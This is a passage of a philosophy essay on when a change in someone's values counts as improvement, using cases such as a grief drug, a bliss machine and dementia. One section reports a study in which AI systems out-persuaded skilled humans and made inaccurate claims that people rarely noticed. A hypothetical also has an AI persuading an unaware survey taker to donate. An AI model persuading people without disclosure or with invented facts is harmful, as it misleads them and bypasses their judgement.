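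In *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), Andrew Franklin-Hall describes Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia. Her daughter notices that family heirlooms are missing and suspects the carers, but finds that her mother has been happily giving the heirlooms to neighbours and friends. Ms. Bell used to care a great deal about keeping them in the family.

Finally, a man taking a paid online survey chats for ten minutes with an AI system instructed to raise money for a children's charity. Nobody has told him that he is talking to an AI. He gives away most of his bonus and leaves convinced that he should care more about distant children.

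In the table, "yes" means that the change passes the test.

| Test | Novel | Bliss machine | Grief drug | Dementia | Persuaded donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True information | Yes | Depends | No | No | Depends |
| Approval beforehand | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Approval afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes, at first |
| Ratified steps | Depends | Depends | No | No | Depends |
| Dependence on content | Yes | No | No | No | Probably not |
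| Recognisable error | No | No | No | No | Depends |
| Competent judges | Depends | Depends | Unknown | No judges | Unknown |
| Many paths | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Probably |
| Moral truth | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Information and approval

The novel passes the test of true information because nothing in it is false. The test therefore seems too loose, since an author can choose which true things to dwell on. An equally accurate novel about a hospice might have made the same reader more generous.

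The carpenter does gain knowledge in the machine, because he learns how its bliss feels. But the machine also trains him through reward, much as food pellets train a rat to press a lever. To separate the two effects, he could try it for a minute. If he learns what the bliss is like in that minute, but his priorities change only after a month of daily visits, then the change probably came from the training rather than the knowledge. This test can also be too strict, because people who come to love a person or a piece of music have usually done more than learn facts about them.

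Only the widow approves of the change beforehand. She does so in the worst week of her life, when she might agree to anything that would stop the pain, and the drug removes her attachment to her husband along with the pain. Her case suggests that people can approve too readily in advance. They can also refuse a change for the better, as the contemptuous man would have refused the friendships that improved him.

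Approval afterwards is the loosest test in the table because a change can produce its own approval, as Fred's pill shows. Ms. Bell is the exception. She is pleased to give away the clock, but to approve of the *change* she would have to compare her present attitude with her old one, and she can't do that if she no longer understands why the clock mattered.

Whether a change passes the test of ratified steps depends on what the person has to approve. The nurse might agree to read one more chapter, and the carpenter to spend one more hour in the machine, without welcoming the effect on their values. The donor could have stopped replying at any point, but he was agreeing to continue a conversation. The drug fails the test because it works all at once. That seems a poor reason to reject it, because the widow could take a weaker version for thirty days, approve each dose, and end up just as indifferent,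 yet the drug would pass.

### Whether any message would have worked

Suppose an orator could convince an audience of anything. If he convinces the nurse to become an egoist, she has good reason to distrust the result, because he could have made her a monk or a nationalist just as easily. By the test of dependence on content, a change in values is suspect if the same process could have led just as easily to very different values.

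The grief drug fails this test because it would remove grief for a cruel husband as readily as for a kind one. Ms. Bell's dementia also fails, because it would have worn away a different commitment if she had held one instead. The machine fails if its reward could attach to anything. If the carpenter received the same reward for stacking bricks, he would presumably come to think stacking bricks was the highest good.

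The novel passes the test because a different message would not have had the same effect. But an idea can persuade people because of its content and still harm them. For example, a story may convert readers by telling them they are better than everyone else. The test therefore detects influences that could push people in any direction, but not those that push everyone in the same bad direction.

It also rules out some of the values people are surest of. A man who loves the town where he grew up would have loved another town if his parents had moved there. A mother would have loved whichever baby she had. Hardly anyone thinks this makes their love a kind of drift.

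The test makes sense for factual beliefs because a method that would convince you of anything is a poor guide to what is true. Someone who thinks there are no independent truths about value can't defend the test for values that way. They can still say that whether a person values something should depend on what it is like, but this is itself a view about how people ought to value things, and a mother could reasonably reject it.

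### A highly persuasive AI

The donor's case is close to a real experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

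The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. Some qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy positions themselves. They had paid time for research, and the best persuaders in most of the groups could win up to £1,000. For a second attempt, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

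| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment used real donations to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a fundraising company that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

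The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed opinions more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were very bad at noticing when their partner was making things up.

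So we learn very little about whether someone's new view is better from the fact that an AI persuaded them. Among people who had opposed a position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI argues for an improvement with 100 people and for a deterioration with another 100, and persuades 48 of each. Half of the 96 converts have improved, the same proportion we would have expected without knowing who was converted. Success would be evidence of improvement only if the AI succeeded more often when it was right. If it persuaded 60 people when arguing for the improvement and 30 when arguing for the deterioration, two thirds of the converts would have improved.

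Nobody has measured those two rates for values, and doing so would be hard without first agreeing which values are better. The results on accuracy give little reason to expect a large difference. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them. So the donor probably fails the test of dependence on content, although nobody had the same AI argue for keeping the money.

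The donor's values may still have improved. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. If those facts were true, and he had thought that small gifts made no difference, he passes the tests of true information and recognisable error. But if the AI had invented the facts, he would have made the same donation and felt just as sure about it.

Such conversations also probably don't change people's values for long. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The donors got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI didn't give a detectably larger share of it than anyone else. One conversation changed what people did that day, but people who talk to an AI every day might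 respond differently.

### When a person can't understand her old values

Doctors and families often have to choose between what a person with dementia approved beforehand and what that person wants now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox rule is to follow the patient's written instructions if there are any. If not, the family uses the patient's past decisions and values to work out what the patient would have chosen, and considers the patient's best interests only when that is impossible.

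The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses a hard case for this rule. Margo has Alzheimer's disease, paints the same picture every day and seems extremely happy. Dworkin supposes that years ago she signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he argues that once people have lost any sense of their lives as a whole, we should look to the views they used to hold. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser wants limits on such documents because she thinks that letting patients die when nothing clearly threatens their present well-being conflicts with what we owe to vulnerable people.

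Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, notes that philosophers have usually given decisive weight to what patients wanted when their dementia began, while clinicians tend to follow what patients want later. She thinks the philosophers' usual view is inadequate. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska also gives more weight to the present, arguing in her later work that a patient's current outlook should be decisive as long as the patient still cares about something.

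Franklin-Hall thinks Jaworska's rule has a strange result. Suppose Ms. Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at 85 but still loves to please her friends. Under the rule, her old wish no longer counts. If she no longer cares about anything at 88, her old wish counts again, although her attitude to the heirlooms hasn't changed.

Franklin-Hall instead considers each value separately. A change is a genuine revision only if the person can still understand and appreciate the old value, because otherwise it makes no sense to ask why she gave it up. His example is Don, who meant to stay a bachelor, found himself with a wife and child, and now finds his old outlook alien. Don can still see what attracted him to a life without family duties, so his change counts as a revision. If Ms. Bell can't grasp why heirlooms ever mattered, she has lost that value to the disease rather than revised it. Her old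 wish then still matters to some degree, but so does the pleasure she now takes in giving. To weigh them, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining that the earlier Ms. Bell could join the conversation, see how she lives now and sympathise with it.

This is a good way to separate a revision from a loss, but it is less useful for separating improvement from deterioration. Don would have revised his values just as genuinely if he had left his family to live alone. And a person might be better off for losing some values, whether or not she could explain the loss. Franklin-Hall allows for this with Friedrich, who despises the elderly and wants others to ignore his simple concerns when he is old. Franklin-Hall says Friedrich's instructions could be so unreasonable that we might set them aside. That verdict depends on a judgement about how people should treat the old, not on Friedrich's ability to understand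 himself.

Under this rule, the widow who takes the grief drug has revised her attitude if she can still feel why someone would mourn her husband and has decided to stop, but she has lost it if she can only recite that widows usually mourn. Her choice to take the drug doesn't settle which of these happened. Franklin-Hall points out that a man who damages his brain in a reckless accident may be to blame for the accident, but it would make no sense to ask him why he gave up the convictions he lost in it.

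### Errors that the earlier self could see

When the father noticed that he punished his son mostly after bad days at work, he corrected what was a mistake by his own standard. Few of the five changes corrected a mistake in this way. Reading the novel didn't show the nurse anything she had overlooked about her patients, for example, and the carpenter was not wrong about his children.

It can be hard to tell which self is making the error. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, describes Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old man paralysed from the neck down by a fall from a horse. A few days later, he tells his wife that he wants to die and asks for his ventilator to be disconnected. Two years earlier, he had considered the possibility of such an accident and told her that he would never prefer death. An intern thinks the trauma has distorted his judgement and wants to refuse his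 request.

Ben-Moshe argues that such interference is easier to justify if the patient could come to see his mistake by deliberating, rather than only through a blow on the head or some other change that bypasses his reason. This distinction explains why the father's change seems better than Fred's. But "could" can be interpreted loosely. Even though Mr. R. has full capacity to make decisions, an intern who disagrees with him can always claim that he would see his error if he were less upset. The mistake may instead be his earlier promise, which he made without knowing what paralysis was like.

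Edelman and colleagues describe another way for a new value to improve on old ones. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when honesty should take priority and when tact should. Her earlier self could recognise this as progress, because she already knew that neither value worked in every situation.

The test of recognisable error is still too strict for people who are deeply mistaken, such as the contemptuous man, who may have no standard by which his contempt looks wrong. The test can also be too loose. A cult recruiter can find a real inconsistency in a student's beliefs and offer the cult's doctrine as the way to remove it. The student will correctly recognise that he was inconsistent, so adopting the doctrine will pass the test.

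### Mill's competent judges

Mr. R. might do well to ask people who have lived for years on a ventilator and remember life without one. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill made this idea a general rule for comparing pleasures. If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures, and are equally capable of enjoying both, clearly prefer one, it is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority's verdict is final. Mill thought such people would prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even if it made them less content, and that a fool who disagreed would do so only because he had never known such a life.

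The obvious objection is that many people know both higher and lower pleasures and choose the lower. Students who loved poetry at twenty often care mainly about comfort at fifty. Mill replied that they had not really chosen. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant, easily killed", and thought that by the time people devote themselves to lower pleasures, they can no longer enjoy the higher ones.

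This reply makes the verdict on the bliss machine depend on whether its users can still enjoy ordinary pleasures. If those pleasures have become dull to them, Mill would disqualify them as judges. If they still enjoy an evening with their children as much as they ever did, and calmly prefer the machine, he would have to accept their judgment or dispute it on other grounds.

The same reply can be used to disqualify almost anyone as a judge. The novel's readers were all altruists once, so they seem to know both sides. An altruist can say that they lost their sympathy for others by reading the book. But an egoist can answer that the altruist lost her capacity to enjoy her own success through years of self-sacrifice. To decide between them, we need a way to tell whether someone has lost a capacity or changed their mind, and we can't use their preference as evidence.

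Mill's rule also fits pleasures better than moral values. He asks which pleasure the judges would prefer if they felt no moral obligation to prefer it. The nurse may visit a difficult patient mainly because she thinks she should. Asking her to ignore that removes much of her altruism and biases the comparison towards the egoist.

Experienced judges are hard to find for the other cases. Someone would have to mourn one death in the ordinary way and another with the drug, and still feel drawn to both ways of mourning. Nobody with advanced dementia can compare Ms. Bell's two outlooks and tell us what they concluded.

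### Many paths and moral truth

If people reach the same value through different books, friendships and religions, no single one of those influences can explain it. Concern for children in need does well on this test, because it appears in traditions that disagree about nearly everything else. The donor's change in values therefore probably passes, even though the conversation that changed him could have changed him in the opposite direction.

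For the novel, the result depends on which paths we count. The book turns readers into egoists whatever else they have read, so if every path must eventually include every book, they all end in egoism, but if some paths can leave it out, egoism looks like the effect of one unusual cause. The bliss machine raises the same problem. Most mourners' pain eases over time, by many routes, but most of them go on caring about the person who died, so the widow's relief passes the test more easily than her indifference.

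This test is too loose where people everywhere share a bias. Favouritism towards one's own group, for example, appears in very different societies, and that doesn't make it admirable. The test is also too strict for values that suit only one person, such as a composer's devotion to an instrument that nobody else plays.

For a moral realist, the moral truth determines whether a change in values is an improvement or drift, but nobody can observe that truth directly. If egoism is true, the novel improved the nurse's values, and her dismay beforehand only showed how mistaken she was. A realist therefore has to treat the other tests as evidence and decide how reliable each one is.

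### Tests that cover each other's failures

The tests of true information and recognisable error work well together. The novel passes the first but fails the second, because it doesn't correct anything the nurse got wrong. A donor might think he had recognised an error when the AI had lied to him, but the first test rules that out. The father passes both. Together, the tests assume that a person's existing standards are the right basis for judging new ones, so no change in someone whose cruelty is consistent and well informed could count as an improvement.

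Requiring approval both before and after a change rules out the changes made by the novel and the machine, which nobody in these cases wanted in advance, and changes that people ask for and then regret. It still allows the grief drug, so anyone who relies on this test has to accept that a person may rightly give up caring about her husband if she wants to and is glad she did. In effect, the test puts control over one's own life above the worth of what one cares about.

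A test could require both dependence on content and Franklin-Hall's condition that the person still understand the old value. A change caused by an orator who could have convinced people of anything would fail, as would one caused by a novel that leaves its readers unable to see why other people's troubles ever moved them. A reader who is still moved by those troubles but chooses a selfish life anyway would pass. The combined test assumes that it is good to be able to appreciate more than one way of living, and a nun whose devotion has become so complete that she can't imagine another life might disagree.

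Competent judges can mislead us when they have all been influenced by the same thing, and people can reach the same value by many routes merely because few have tried the alternative. So we could look for judges who reached the new value by different routes and have lived with both the old value and the new one. If former egoists who became generous through friendship, religion or argument all preferred their new lives, and could still enjoy getting their own way, that would be better evidence than unanimous agreement among the novel's readers. But this test gives a lot of weight to what suits most people, and it counts against the rare person who sees something that others have missed.

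### Choosing a test

A sceptic can say that this only moves the disagreement to the choice of test. People who prize loyalty to their past will choose approval beforehand, and adventurous people will choose approval afterwards. Before reading the novel, the nurse will prefer a test that it fails, and afterwards she will prefer one that it passes. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about economists who try to correct people's preferences for ignorance or addiction. A ranking of preferences doesn't determine what counts as full information or which circumstances make a choice untrustworthy, so the economists have to bring in value judgements from outside.

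The sceptic is right that no test is neutral, and testing the tests would lead back to the circularity that affects idealisation in general. But people can share enough values to agree about many changes. Fred's gravel pill fails nearly every test except approval afterwards, so someone who values truth and someone who values loyalty to the past can both reject it. Counting how many tests a change passes would be a poor way to judge it. Approval beforehand and ratified steps overlap so much that counting both would give the present self's wishes double weight, and anyone could invent a tenth test to change the total.

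The nurse can also choose her test before she knows whether the change she is worried about would pass it. She might recall a childhood prejudice that she is now certain she was right to lose, and ask which tests that change would have passed. If losing the prejudice would have failed a test she had thought of using on the novel, she has a reason to loosen that test or rely on another. The sceptic will reply that she is still using her present values, because they make her certain about the prejudice. That is true, and an egoist could check her own tests in the same way against changes she was sure about.
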